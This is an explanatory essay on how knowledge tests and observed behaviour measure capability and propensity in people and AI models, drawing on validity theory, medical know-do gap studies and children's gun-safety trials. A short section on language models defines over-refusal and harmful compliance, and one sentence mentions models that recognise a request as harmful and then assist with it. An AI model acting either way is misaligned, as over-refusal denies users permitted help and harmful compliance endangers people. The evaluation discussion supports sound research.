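# Knowledge tests and elicited behaviour as measures of what people and AI models can and will do

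## Capacity, knowledge and behaviour

Knowledge tests and tests of elicited behaviour are two ways to find out what a person or an AI model can and will do. A knowledge test, such as the written part of a driving exam, scores what a subject states, recognises or judges to be correct. A test of elicited behaviour sets up a situation in which the subject could act and records what the subject does. Schools, medical boards and psychologists have used both for decades, and AI developers have used them for a few years. The two often give different results. For example, a child can recite the rule about leaving a gun alone and then pick one up.

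Examiners cannot observe a capacity directly, so they infer it from what the subject says or does. A driving examiner, for example, sees ticks on an answer sheet or a car stopping at a junction, and infers a lasting capacity that the driver will also show on other days and other roads. Both inferences can fail, since people say what they think the examiner wants to hear and drive unusually well for the forty minutes of a test.

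### Can and will

A capability is what a subject can do under suitable conditions when it tries. A propensity is what it tends to do in a given kind of situation, whatever its abilities. For example, a postman who has worked in an old town for thirty years has the capability to give lost visitors good directions, but he dislikes strangers and walks on when asked, so he has no propensity to give any. A student who arrived last week has the propensity to give directions and stops for everyone, but lacks the capability to give good ones and sends half the visitors the wrong way.

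A statement about a propensity has to say whether it concerns attempting an act or succeeding at it. Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, held in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that whoever tends to do a thing can do it. The student fits this claim, although she looks like a counterexample, because she tends to offer directions and she can do that. Giving correct directions is a different act.

The two attributes also call for different evidence. To learn what the postman can do, an evaluator should ask him to try, perhaps pay him, and give him more than one attempt. Payment draws out his knowledge of the town, but it also removes the reluctance he would show on an ordinary wet day, so an evaluator who wants to observe his usual behaviour has to leave him alone.

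### Two older distinctions

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that language in concrete situations. English grammar permits the sentence "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit ran away", since it only puts one relative clause inside another, yet most people who hear it get lost. With pencil and paper they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse ran away. On Chomsky's account, they know the grammar but run out of memory when applying it as they listen.

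The distinction between competence and performance is useful but a little dangerous, because anyone who wants to credit a subject with some competence can blame every failure on performance, and then no result will ever count against the claim. The pencil makes the case of the mouse convincing, because a particular obstacle got in the way and the subject succeeded when somebody removed it. Competence in this sense also differs from doing well on a knowledge test. Most native speakers can judge whether a sentence obeys the rules of their grammar, but they cannot state those rules.

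Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. He was attacking the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then applying it. He argued that people can consult rules well or badly, since they must pick the right rule for the moment. If consulting a rule well required consulting another rule first, nobody could ever start. So at least some knowing how cannot rest on prior knowing that. In chess, for example, a player who can recite all the maxims may still blunder, and a good player may hardly be able to put a maxim into words.

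Philosophers still dispute whether knowing how is distinct from knowing that. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied to Ryle in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing how to ride a bicycle is a kind of knowing that. On their account, the rider knows of some way of riding that it is a way for them to ride, and grasps this in a practical manner. The dispute matters less for test design than one might expect, because even if Stanley and Williamson are right, a rider may hold the knowledge in a form that a written exam does not draw out. Neither Ryle's distinction nor Chomsky's covers propensity, which is what someone tends to do. The postman knows that the cathedral lies behind the market and knows how to explain the route, but he still leaves the visitors lost.

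### Miller's four levels

Medical education has a scheme that includes propensity, or something close to it. In *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (1990), George Miller proposed a pyramid of four levels, each with its own assessment methods. According to *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016), he started from the view that no single method could assess the whole of medical practice. The table applies the scheme to hand-washing on a hospital ward.

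| Level | What the doctor does | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | States when to wash hands | Written test of facts |
| Knows how | Reads a case and marks the moments for washing | Written test with cases |
| Shows how | Washes at those moments in front of an examiner, with an actor as patient | Role play |
| Does | Washes at those moments on an ordinary shift | Unannounced observation |

*Work based assessment* (Norcini, 2003) calls Miller's four levels knowledge, competence, performance and action. The important distinction is between the top level and the rest, because action is what happens in practice, as opposed to an artificial testing situation. These terms can confuse readers who know them from philosophy or linguistics. Miller's "knows how" is tested with written case problems, so Ryle would have counted much of it as knowing that. Ryle's knowing how first becomes visible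 one level up, when the doctor has to show it. Norcini's "competence" and "performance" also differ in meaning from Chomsky's.

In a role-play test, the subject is told about the test and acts out what it would do. Such tests belong at the third level. According to *Entrustment Decision Making* (2021), Miller had high hopes for simulation at this level, while the assessment of doctors at work was still largely uncharted when he wrote. Unannounced observation belongs at the top. One version, in which an actor books an appointment as an ordinary patient, is hard to place because the visit is staged but the doctor treats it as real work. This is an in situ test, a staged but realistic situation in which the subject does not know that anyone is assessing it. It belongs near the top only while the doctor suspects nothing.

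Each level of the pyramid often rests on the one below, but the chess player who cannot state the maxims shows that it need not. A result at the top level can also be ambiguous. If a doctor on the ward does not wash her hands, the observer cannot tell whether she lacks the skill or does not bother, and needs the role play to find out. *Assessment of professional competence*, a review that covers Miller's levels from the bottom up, describes the finding that competence is specific rather than generic as one of the best-documented lessons of the field. Skill with one kind of case is therefore weak evidence of skill with another.

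### What a score measures

The scores from all of these tests need interpretation. The attribute a tester wants a score to measure is called a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) established the term in testing theory, defining a construct as an attribute that people are assumed to have and that their test results are taken to reflect. Anxiety and arithmetical ability are both constructs. We can observe a racing heart or answers to a questionnaire, but not anxiety itself.

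Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it under the same conditions. Classical test theory, the oldest statistical account of it, splits an observed score X into two parts:

X = T + E

T is the average that a person would score over endless independent repetitions, and E is the chance departure from that average on one occasion. Across a group of people, reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T:

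reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

If observed scores have a variance of 100 and chance accounts for 20 of it, reliability is 0.8.

The name "true score" misleads people into taking T for the construct. T contains everything that stays the same from one repetition to the next, including a knack for multiple-choice questions or a habit of agreeing with whoever asks. These are method effects, which come from the form of the test rather than from the construct. Repeating the test will never reveal them, because they recur every time. A quiz on street names could rank the postman above the student every week for a year, with a reliability close to 1, and still be wrong about which of them stops for visitors.

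Validity now usually means how well evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score, a definition close to the wording of the American Educational Research Association's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Kane (2013) develops this view in detail in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. He argues that testers validate a proposed interpretation or use, never the test itself. They first write out the claim as an argument, including every inference from the answers to the conclusion and every assumption behind it, and then check whether the argument is complete and its assumptions are plausible.

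Someone might argue from the street quiz that because the subject named twenty streets correctly, she knows the streets of the town, so she can direct a visitor, and therefore she will. The first inference assumes that the twenty streets are a fair sample. The second assumes that a person who can name streets can also describe a route. The third assumes that she is willing to help, which the quiz doesn't test.

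Kane argues that more ambitious claims need more support, although they also tend to be more useful. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, gives the example of twenty questions on statistical hypothesis testing. If the scores are used only as a mark for one course, checking that the questions match what the course set out to teach may be enough. If a university treats the same scores as a sign of statistical aptitude, or uses them to place students in programmes, it needs much stronger evidence. Kane also separates the interpretation of scores from their use. Showing that scores mean what the tester says does not justify a particular use of them, and harmful consequences can make a use unacceptable without undermining the interpretation.

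Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think that this complicates a simple matter. On their definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the scores. Validity is then a property that a test either has or lacks. A thermometer would be valid for temperature even if nobody had ever checked it. Validation is the separate activity of gathering evidence, which can make an invalid test look valid or a valid test look invalid.

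They are arguing partly against Cronbach and Meehl, who held that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws. In such a network, anxiety might be defined as whatever rises with depression and falls with self-esteem. The worry is that too many things fit that definition. Hathcoat reports fairly wide agreement that nobody in education or the social sciences has found laws strict enough to define constructs this way.

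Borsboom and his co-authors argue that researchers should study the process that leads from the attribute to the response. Hathcoat describes their favourite example, in which children predict whether a balance scale will tip. Developmental theories describe which strategies children use at each stage. A child who attends only to the number of weights will answer correctly when the weights on both sides hang at the same distance from the middle, but incorrectly when the side with fewer weights tips the scale because they hang farther out. Researchers can therefore build items on which each strategy produces a known pattern of right and wrong answers, and use a child's answers to infer the strategy.

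The example is a rather favourable one, since few attributes have such a good theory. Hathcoat objects that Borsboom has said little about how to establish the causal claim for other attributes. A statistical model in which one hidden attribute causes all the scores may fit the data well, but several rival models may fit equally well. The definition also leaves out questions that testers must answer, such as whether an admissions test is useful for admissions. Kane's approach includes those questions but offers little account of what it means to measure something. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek blames the word "validity" itself, which he thinks covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether to use it.

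The two positions are closer in practice than in principle. Hathcoat points out that someone who follows Kane can take Borsboom's causal claim as the interpretation to defend. For a capability, that is probably the right choice, because the tester wants to know whether skill produced the score. Propensities are harder because the causal claim requires the attribute to exist. The postman may have one habit for wet days and another for dry days, and no general level of helpfulness.

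### Language models and refusal

A language model is a computer system that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word of a sequence. Developers usually test it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers often report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, although users care more about whether a system can do mathematics than about its score on a particular mathematics benchmark. The statistical models that psychologists use to find the abilities behind test scores do not transfer cleanly to language models. When Kearns applied one to a large collection of benchmark results, the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for the size of the language models. This would be the problem Borsboom describes, in which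 the scores reflect something real other than the ability being tested.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% included any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

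Harmlessness matters here because developers train for it. A chat model starts as a predictor of text. The developer then trains it further on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a reply that declines. Later, people, or another model working from written principles, compare alternative replies to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model to make replies like the preferred ones more likely. The preferred reply declines a request to help poison someone but answers a question about which cleaning products are unsafe to mix.

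A refusal declines a request, which is different from failing at it or misunderstanding it. Harmful compliance is giving substantive help with a harmful request, and over-refusal is declining a harmless one. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes what it tends to say, but does not necessarily erase what it learned from its training text. A refusal is therefore mainly evidence about the model's propensity, and only weak evidence about what it could do.

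A model's prompt consists of the user's message, any standing instructions from the developer and the earlier turns of the conversation. A model's output can include tool calls as well as text for a person to read. A tool call is a structured instruction that makes outside software act, for example by sending an email, running a program or deleting a file. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model refuses therefore has to check both its text and its tool calls.

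A rater, who may be a person or a model, must then sort the responses into refusals, harmful compliance and other responses. A language model used as a rater is called a judge model. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks on many subjects, including refusal, and found that 17.1% used a judge model for at least part of the scoring and 3.1% used only a judge model.

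## What a knowledge test can show

A hospital that gives its staff a written test on hand-washing usually wants to know whether they will wash their hands. To get from the answers to the ward, it needs three premises:

1. The right answers come from knowledge.
2. The act draws on that knowledge.
3. Everything else the act needs, such as time, soap and willingness, is present.

A nurse may get full marks on a test and then not wash her hands, and a child may recite the rule about guns and then pick one up. Either could have gone wrong at any of these points, and the test result would be the same whichever it was.

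### Right answers without knowledge

Multiple-choice tests reward luck. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and a nurse gets 70 right and 30 wrong. If she picked blindly whenever she did not know, she should have hit the right option on a quarter of her guesses and missed on three quarters. Her 30 wrong answers then imply about 40 guesses, and the 10 lucky ones sit among her 70 right answers. So she knew about 60. With R right answers, W wrong answers and k options per question, the correction for guessing is:

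corrected score = R − W/(k − 1) = 70 − 30/3 = 60

The result is only an estimate, because luck varies. Someone who guesses at 40 such questions gets 10 right on average but could easily get 7 or 13, which would make the corrected score 56 or 64.

The assumption of blind guessing causes more trouble, because the formula gives 60 to every nurse with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, whether or not she guessed blindly. A second nurse with those results may have known 70 answers and held firm misconceptions about the other 30 questions, so the correction takes off 10 points for guesses she did not make. A third may have known only 40 answers but ruled out two of the four options on each of the other 60 questions, and so guessed half of them correctly.

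The correction does not change the candidates' ranking if everyone answers every question, because a higher R then always means a higher corrected score. It can change the ranking when some candidates leave questions blank and others guess.

No formula removes cueing, in which the question itself helps with the answer. A nurse who could not recall a drug's name may recognise it in a list of four. Open questions have no such list, but their wording can still give the answer away. Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015), in *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care for Childhood Diarrhea*, described a two-year-old boy with loose stools to 340 health practitioners in rural Bihar, India. Nearly all of them offered a diagnosis, and 74.5% of those diagnoses were correct. The researchers found this unsurprising because the local name for the correct diagnosis is a term for loose stools.

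These practitioners would have seemed fairly competent if judged only on their diagnoses, but they did much worse where they had to supply something themselves. Only 13.2% asked about blood or mucus in the stools, which helps to tell a simple viral infection from possible dysentery. When the interviewers asked at the end whether the prescription included antibiotics, 12.6% wrongly said no.

### Knowledge that the act does not use

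Someone may know the answers and still act on something else. The classic evidence comes from three experiments by the Oxford psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent, published in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (1984). People learned to control a simulated system on a computer and then answered written questions about it.

One of the systems was a sugar factory, which Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, describe in detail. On each turn the player chooses a workforce of 100 to 1,200 people, sees how much sugar the factory makes, and tries to bring the output to 9,000 tons. With the workforce W in hundreds and the output P in thousands of tons, the factory follows this rule:

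P (this turn) = 2 × W − P (last turn)

If the factory made 5,000 tons last turn and the player now employs 800 workers, the output is 2 × 8 − 5 = 11, or 11,000 tons. The output cannot fall below 1,000 tons or rise above 12,000. On about two thirds of turns the program also moves the result up or down by 1,000 tons, so the same choice can have different effects. In a typical question afterwards, the player had to predict what the factory would produce if its current output was 6,000 tons and the player next employed 900 workers. The answer is 12,000 tons.

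Practice made Berry and Broadbent's players better at controlling the systems but no better at answering the questions. Verbal instruction improved the answers but not control. Instruction did improve control when the players also had to talk aloud as they worked, although talking aloud without instruction improved neither measure.

The instruction result is the bigger problem for a tester, because instruction raised scores on the knowledge test without changing how well players ran the factory. The effect of talking aloud suggests that the instructed players had learned something usable but were not applying it. The practice result shows that a poor score on the questions did not mean a player was bad at running the factory.

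Berry and Broadbent also reported that players who controlled the system better tended to answer questions about it worse. Over ten comparisons, the correlation between control and answers averaged −0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Psychologists took this as a sign of two separate ways of learning that interfere with each other, one that people can report and one that they cannot.

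Berry later helped develop a less dramatic explanation. Good players keep the factory near 9,000 tons and so see the same few situations repeatedly, while bad players' output varies widely, which exposes them to many more of the situations the questions cover. Buchner and colleagues tested this on 38 students in Bonn, who played two rounds of 30 turns. In the second round, students who had met more different situations tended to spend fewer turns on target (a correlation of −0.40) and answer more questions correctly (0.37).

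The direct correlation between control and answers was only −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. It was −0.73 among 28 students whom a statistical program separated from the rest, most of whom had learned either almost nothing or nearly everything. But the program had sorted the students by these same two scores, which makes the −0.73 weaker evidence. In a second experiment, with 81 students, those whose target changed from round to round met more situations than the others but answered fewer questions correctly, perhaps because they had too much to remember.

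The most useful finding for a test designer came from a simulation. Five of the Bonn students had said that one should keep about 900 workers to get 9,000 tons. This describes the factory poorly because it ignores the previous output. Buchner and colleagues simulated 5,000 players who employed 900 workers on every turn, regardless of the result. These players were on target for an average of 10.3 turns out of 30, compared with about 9 for the real students. A person can therefore perform decently with a rule of thumb like this, and a tester cannot detect the rule by asking how the factory moves from one output to the next.

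Buchner and colleagues conclude that researchers must check that two measures require the same information before interpreting a split between them. This is good advice for the practice result too, because the players may have learned something that nobody asked about. It does not explain the instruction result, and Buchner and colleagues limit their argument to the negative correlations. In two later experiments, Berry and Broadbent found that the split depends heavily on how noticeable the relationship governing the task is. Washing one's hands before touching a patient is a short rule tied to a visible moment, so the written answer and the act should at least draw on the same information. Reading an X-ray is probably more like the sugar factory task, where the answer and the act may draw on different information.

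### Knowing and doing in medicine

A person can have the right knowledge in the right form and still not act on it when something else is missing. Researchers can make an unusually direct check for this in medicine by comparing what a doctor says he or she would do with what the same doctor does. In a vignette, they describe a patient, and the doctor says what he or she would ask, examine and prescribe. They also send the doctor a standardised patient, an actor who poses as an ordinary patient with the same case and, straight after the visit, records what the doctor did. They call the difference the know-do gap.

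Mohanan and colleagues gave 340 practitioners in Bihar vignettes on diarrhoea and pneumonia. Four in five had no formal medical degree. The researchers then sent each practitioner an actor playing the father of a two-year-old who had stayed at home. The actor described a case of either diarrhoea or pneumonia, chosen at random. The right treatment for diarrhoea was oral rehydration salts, which are cheap and prevent dehydration, with no unnecessary drugs.

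In the vignette, 72.4% of practitioners said they would give the salts, often along with other drugs, but only 17.4% gave them to the actor. The share offering potentially harmful drugs without the salts rose from 20.9% in the vignette to 71.9% with the actor. The average visit for diarrhoea lasted 1.6 minutes.

The researchers found no such drop for pneumonia, which practitioners treated correctly in only 8.8% of vignettes and 13.0% of visits. The visit figure is an upper bound, because the researchers could not check whether practitioners referred the child to a hospital. Mohanan and colleagues suspect that many practitioners prescribe antibiotics whatever the illness. Because pneumonia does require antibiotics, some of the correct prescriptions probably owed little to knowledge of pneumonia.

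Peabody and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about written cases in *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000). They randomly chose ten doctors from each of two American veterans' hospitals. Each doctor saw actors presenting eight cases and also answered written vignettes of the same cases. The doctors met 76.2% of the quality criteria with the actors, 71.0% in the vignettes and 65.6% according to the medical records of the actors' visits.

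| Measure | Vignette | Unannounced actor |
|---|---|---|
| Bihar: gave rehydration salts for diarrhoea, with or without other drugs | 72.4% | 17.4% |
| Bihar: gave potentially harmful drugs for diarrhoea and no salts | 20.9% | 71.9% |
| Bihar: fully correct treatment for diarrhoea | 3.5% | 0% |
| Bihar: correct drugs for pneumonia | 8.8% | 13.0% |
| United States: quality criteria met, four common conditions | 71.0% | 76.2% |

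The American doctors did slightly more than they said they would. A later study by Peabody's team covered 116 physicians at two veterans' hospitals and two large private centres. His university reported (UCSF, 2004) that vignettes on a computer again matched what the actors had seen more closely than medical records did.

Results elsewhere usually look more like the one for diarrhoea in Bihar. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, a review of work in poorer countries, reports that most studies find this gap. In China and Delhi, researchers sent providers actors who reported two to three weeks of cough and fever, which should make a doctor suspect tuberculosis, and some weeks later gave the providers the same case as a vignette. According to *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients*, the share of providers choosing a chest X-ray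 or a sputum test was higher in the vignettes than with the actors, by 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi.

Working conditions probably explain much of the contrast with the American hospitals. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* treats vignettes as a valid measure of knowledge but a much less effective measure of practice, and raises particular concern about practitioners who work independently with little oversight. Most of the practitioners in Bihar worked this way, in private practices. The American doctors worked in large institutions, many alongside teachers or trainees. They also had more training, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because practitioners in Bihar failed to give a treatment they had named themselves.

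What providers prescribe also depends on what they think patients want, and a vignette involves no real patient. In *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?*, Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues (2024) used randomised experiments to study why Indian providers withhold rehydration salts. When patients expressed a preference for the salts, prescribing rose by 27 percentage points. Ensuring that providers had them in stock raised it by 7 points. Removing the financial incentive to sell something else made no difference on average, although it did at pharmacies. Wagner and colleagues estimate that the belief that patients do not want the salts explains 42% of the underprescribing, while lack of stock explains 6% and financial incentives 5%.

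What the researchers measured may also explain some of the contrast. Peabody and colleagues averaged over many criteria, from taking a history to choosing a treatment, and an average can hide a large gap on one item. Something similar happened in Bihar, where practitioners asked an average of 2.9 diagnostic questions in the diarrhoea vignette and 2.7 with the actor, although the two lists of questions differed somewhat. The averages were close, but the children would still have been given the wrong drugs.

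A gap can also arise because one test is harder than the other. In *What do health workers in Timor-Leste want, know and do?*, doctors scored 0.65 for history-taking in vignettes and 0.54 in observed consultations, which looks like the usual gap between knowledge and practice. But for treatment they scored 0.59 in vignettes and 0.74 in practice, probably because the vignettes described harder cases than the doctors usually see, or because the doctors misunderstood them. The same doctors washed their hands in slightly more than 20% of observed consultations and in fewer than 10% of simulated ones. They may have washed because someone was watching, or few people may think to mention handwashing in a simulation. Studies that use the same case twice, as those in Bihar and the American hospitals did, avoid the problem of unequal cases.

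### Weak correlations and noisy measures

Group averages do not show whether the people who know more also do more, which an employer choosing between two applicants wants to know. Peabody and colleagues recommend vignettes for measuring the care given by a group of physicians. A group's average score on the vignettes can be close to its average in the clinic even if the doctors who do best on the vignettes are not the best in the clinic.

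*A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1997) pooled 34 studies of training at work and examined how individuals' knowledge related to their behaviour. Knowledge at the end of a course had an average correlation of 0.11 with later behaviour on the job, which means the two shared about 1% of their variance (the square of the correlation). For knowledge that trainees retained some time later, the correlation was 0.08. Demonstrating the skill in training predicted behaviour a little better, at 0.18, but so did trainees' opinion of how useful the course had been.

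Before giving up on knowledge tests, one should ask how good the measures were. Random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation. If the chance errors in the two measures are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they add nothing to the tendency of the two scores to rise and fall together, but they do spread out each set of scores. A correlation divides the first quantity by the second, so it shrinks:

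observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose that the true correlation between knowledge and behaviour is 0.6, and that the knowledge test has a reliability of 0.7 and the behaviour measure a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation will be 0.6 × √(0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.355. A reader who took that figure at face value would conclude that knowledge and behaviour share 13% of their variance, when they actually share 36%.

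A reliability of 0.5 is a reasonable assumption for measures of behaviour at work, which often rest on a supervisor's impression or a single visit. In Bihar, each practitioner met one actor, once. The practitioners' characteristics, including their knowledge, explained only 12% to 20% of the variation in their performance, and some of the rest must be due to chance differences on the day of the visit.

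Correcting for attenuation raises the correlation only a little, however. If 0.11 is an observed correlation and the two reliabilities are the same as before, the true correlation would be 0.11 / 0.59, or about 0.19. A true correlation of 0.6 would require both measures to have reliabilities of around 0.18, and nobody should use measures that unreliable. A narrow range of scores may also hide some of the relationship. If nearly everyone leaves a course with nine answers out of ten correct, the test can do little to distinguish people who will behave differently later.

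Random error also cannot turn a positive relationship into a reliably negative one or push a group's average consistently in one direction, so it does not explain why 72.4% of practitioners recommended the salts but only 17.4% handed them over.

### Where a knowledge test is the right instrument

A knowledge test is suitable when the tester only wants to make a claim about knowledge, as in a final anatomy exam. It is also useful when the act is too rare or too dangerous to stage. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* reports that researchers in Tanzania used vignettes on tuberculosis because too few patients with the disease came to the clinics for an observer to wait for one. A vignette can also describe an emergency, such as a child who is about to stop breathing, whereas actors can only present complaints that put nobody at risk, which is why the sick child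 in Bihar stayed at home.

A knowledge test is also well suited to finding out why someone acted wrongly. If a doctor gives the actor the wrong treatment and makes the same mistake on the vignette, she may need teaching. If she gets the vignette right, more teaching on the same material is unlikely to help, and the researcher should look at her workload, her supplies or what her patients ask for. *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* made this comparison for angina and diabetes in rural China, so that officials could tell whether poor knowledge, poor incentives or both caused poor care. The same reasoning applies to AI models that identify a request as harmful and then assist with it.

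In Bihar, the comparison suggests different ways to improve care for the two illnesses. Mohanan and colleagues conclude from the diarrhoea results that training aimed at knowledge alone is not enough. For pneumonia, only 24.1% of practitioners asked in the vignette whether the child was breathing fast, so they still had much to learn. The knowledge test could not identify what kept practitioners from providing rehydration salts. To find out, Wagner and colleagues had to vary the patients' requests, the stock and the incentives.

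The diagnosis can go wrong if the test measures knowledge in a form that the task does not require. A trainer who saw only the questionnaire answers of Berry and Broadbent's practised players would have sent the players for instruction. That would have improved their answers but probably not their control of the task.

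## What elicited behaviour can show

An observer who watches someone act does not have to infer the behaviour from answers to questions. If a child finds a gun in a staged test, leaves it alone and tells a teacher, she was able and willing to do so on that occasion. The observer must still assume that she would do the same in situations nobody had staged, and the safety of that assumption depends largely on how the test was set up.

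### Saying, showing and doing

Testers can ask a child to describe an act, ask her to perform it, or put her in a situation that calls for it. *Teaching skills to second and third grade children to prevent gun play* (Kelso, Miltenberger and colleagues, 2007) reports using all three methods with 28 American children aged eight and nine. Most had just learned what to do if they found a gun: stop, don't touch it, leave the area and tell an adult.

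In the self-report test, a researcher asked what the child would do if, for example, she found a gun under the steps in a friend's backyard. In the role-play test, the researcher put an object in a room and asked the child to pretend it was a gun in a box in the attic and act out what she would do. In the in situ test, a member of staff or a stranger sent the child alone into another room to do a task. A real gun from the police, which could not fire, lay where she would find it. The researchers watched from out of sight or on video.

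The self-report test is close to a knowledge test, since the child only has to state the rule. In role play, she also has to carry it out, and a child who can say "leave the area" may take two steps back and stand there looking at the gun. But the researcher is present during role play and has just told her that there is a gun and that she should respond to it now. The in situ test removes this help, so the child has to notice the gun, think of the rule without a prompt, and prefer following it to picking up the gun.

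Kelso and colleagues scored all three tests on one scale:

| Score | What the child did, described or acted out |
|---|---|
| 0 | Touched the gun, whatever she did next |
| 1 | Did not touch it, but neither left at once nor told an adult |
| 2 | Did not touch it and left at once, but told nobody |
| 3 | Did not touch it, left at once and told an adult |

### Children who find a gun

The three tests differed most in an earlier experiment with younger children. In *An evaluation of two procedures for training skills to prevent gun play*, Himle, Miltenberger and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned 31 four- and five-year-olds in a midwestern American city to one of three groups. One group went through the National Rifle Association's Eddie Eagle GunSafe Program, which teaches the four-part rule with a video, posters and colouring pages. A second had behavioural skills training, in which a trainer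 explains the rule, demonstrates it, has each child practise it and corrects mistakes. The third had no training. The researchers then rated each child from 0 to 3 on reciting the rule, on acting it out under supervision and on what the child did in a realistic situation.

Both programmes taught children to recite the message, but only the one with skills training taught them to act it out. Neither taught them to use the skills when they found a gun while alone and did not know that anyone was assessing them.

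A researcher who tested only recitation would have reported that both programmes worked, and one who stopped at the role play would have recommended skills training. Together, the three results also suggest why each programme failed. The Eddie Eagle children had probably learned to recite the rule without learning to carry it out. The children given skills training could carry it out, so they must have lacked something needed only when they were alone, such as recognising that the rule applied or wanting to follow it.

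Youth Today's *Eagle Feathers Fly* (2002) quotes an NRA representative on the programme's aim: "We want them to know what to do when they find a gun unattended." By that standard, the programme succeeded. Kane would point out, though, that parents who leave a pistol in an unlocked drawer because their son has taken the course are relying on a much more ambitious claim, that he will do what he was taught.

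Older children did better, at least in one experiment. According to Kelso and colleagues, Gatheridge and others (2004) compared the same two programmes with six- and seven-year-olds. The children with skills training could say what to do, show it, and do it when they were alone and found a gun. The Eddie Eagle children could still only say what to do. Kelso's own experiment tested eight- and nine-year-olds, so it should have given the clearest result, but it did not. In the table, "yes" means that the group did better than untrained children of the same age.

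| Age and training | Says what to do | Role play | In situ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5, Eddie Eagle | Yes | No | No |
| 4–5, skills training | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6–7, Eddie Eagle | Yes | No | No |
| 6–7, skills training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8–9, Eddie Eagle | Yes | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| 8–9, skills training | Yes | Yes | No clear difference |

The Eddie Eagle group in Kelso's experiment averaged a perfect 3.00 when describing what they would do, 2.70 in the role play and 2.00 in situ. The skills training group averaged 2.78, 3.00 and 2.22, and the untrained children averaged 1.67, 1.78 and 1.50. Training consisted of a single session of 45 minutes to an hour, while earlier studies of skills training had typically used five sessions. The untrained children also did better in situ than those in the two earlier experiments, who averaged 0.8 and 0.7, which left less room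 for training to improve scores.

With groups this small, finding no clear difference is weak evidence that the training had no effect. None of the nine children with skills training touched the gun, compared with two of the eight untrained children who took the in situ test. This could be chance, because if two of these 17 children would have touched a gun regardless of training, both would be in the untrained group about one time in five (8/17 × 7/16 ≈ 0.21). It could also be a real benefit that an experiment of this size cannot confirm.

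A larger trial by Hardy (2002), *Teaching firearm safety to children*, found no evidence of a benefit. She randomly assigned 34 children aged four to seven to a week-long skills-based programme, and 36 to a control group. She then watched pairs of children play where they could reach a semi-automatic pistol. 53% of the pairs played with it, and children from the programme were no more careful than the others. Parents had also predicted their children's interest in guns poorly.

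Hardy's result is hard to compare with Gatheridge's because Hardy tested children with other children present, while Gatheridge tested them alone. A friend can dare a child to pick up a gun or talk the child out of it, and testing children alone cannot show either effect. However, most other programmes have done no better than Hardy's. *Study protocol: developing and evaluating an interactive web platform* cites two systematic reviews which suggest that most gun-safety programmes for children are ineffective. Many of the trials either found no effect or found that children gained basic knowledge without behaving more safely.

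### Training on the spot

If children can show a skill but do not use it, one remedy is to teach them at the moment they fail to use it. During in situ training, a trainer walks in on a child who has found the gun and not followed the rule, tells her what she should have done and has her practise it on the spot. In a second study from 2004, *Teaching safety skills to children to prevent gun play*, Himle and colleagues gave eight preschoolers skills training. Three of them then used the skills when they found a gun, and the other five did so after in situ training. In Gatheridge's experiment, 13 children taught with the Eddie Eagle programme had failed in situ, and 11 of them used the skills after a single session of in situ training.

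The method also works for other dangers. *Evaluation Of Behavioral Skills Training For Teaching Abduction-Prevention Skills To Young Children* (Johnson, Miltenberger and colleagues, 2005) combined the two kinds of training to teach 13 preschoolers how to respond when a stranger tries to lead them away. All 13 learned the skills and still used them in staged encounters two weeks and a month later.

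The older children in Kelso's study were slower to succeed. Ten of the 19 trained children failed their first in situ test. Five of the ten succeeded after one session on the spot, and four needed two or three. The tenth failed twice more before becoming unavailable for further tests.

The most informative failure is reported in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Teaching Package Utilizing Behavioral Skills Training* (Hanratty, Miltenberger and Florentino, 2016). A teacher at a preschool in a poor urban area trained five four-year-olds in gun safety. Before the training, every child had either touched the gun or stayed in the room with it. On 21% of the occasions when a child touched the gun, the child pointed it at himself or herself. The teacher's training did not change their behaviour, perhaps because she left out some of the practice and feedback. The researchers then trained two of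 the children on the spot, and each followed the rule once but did not keep it up.

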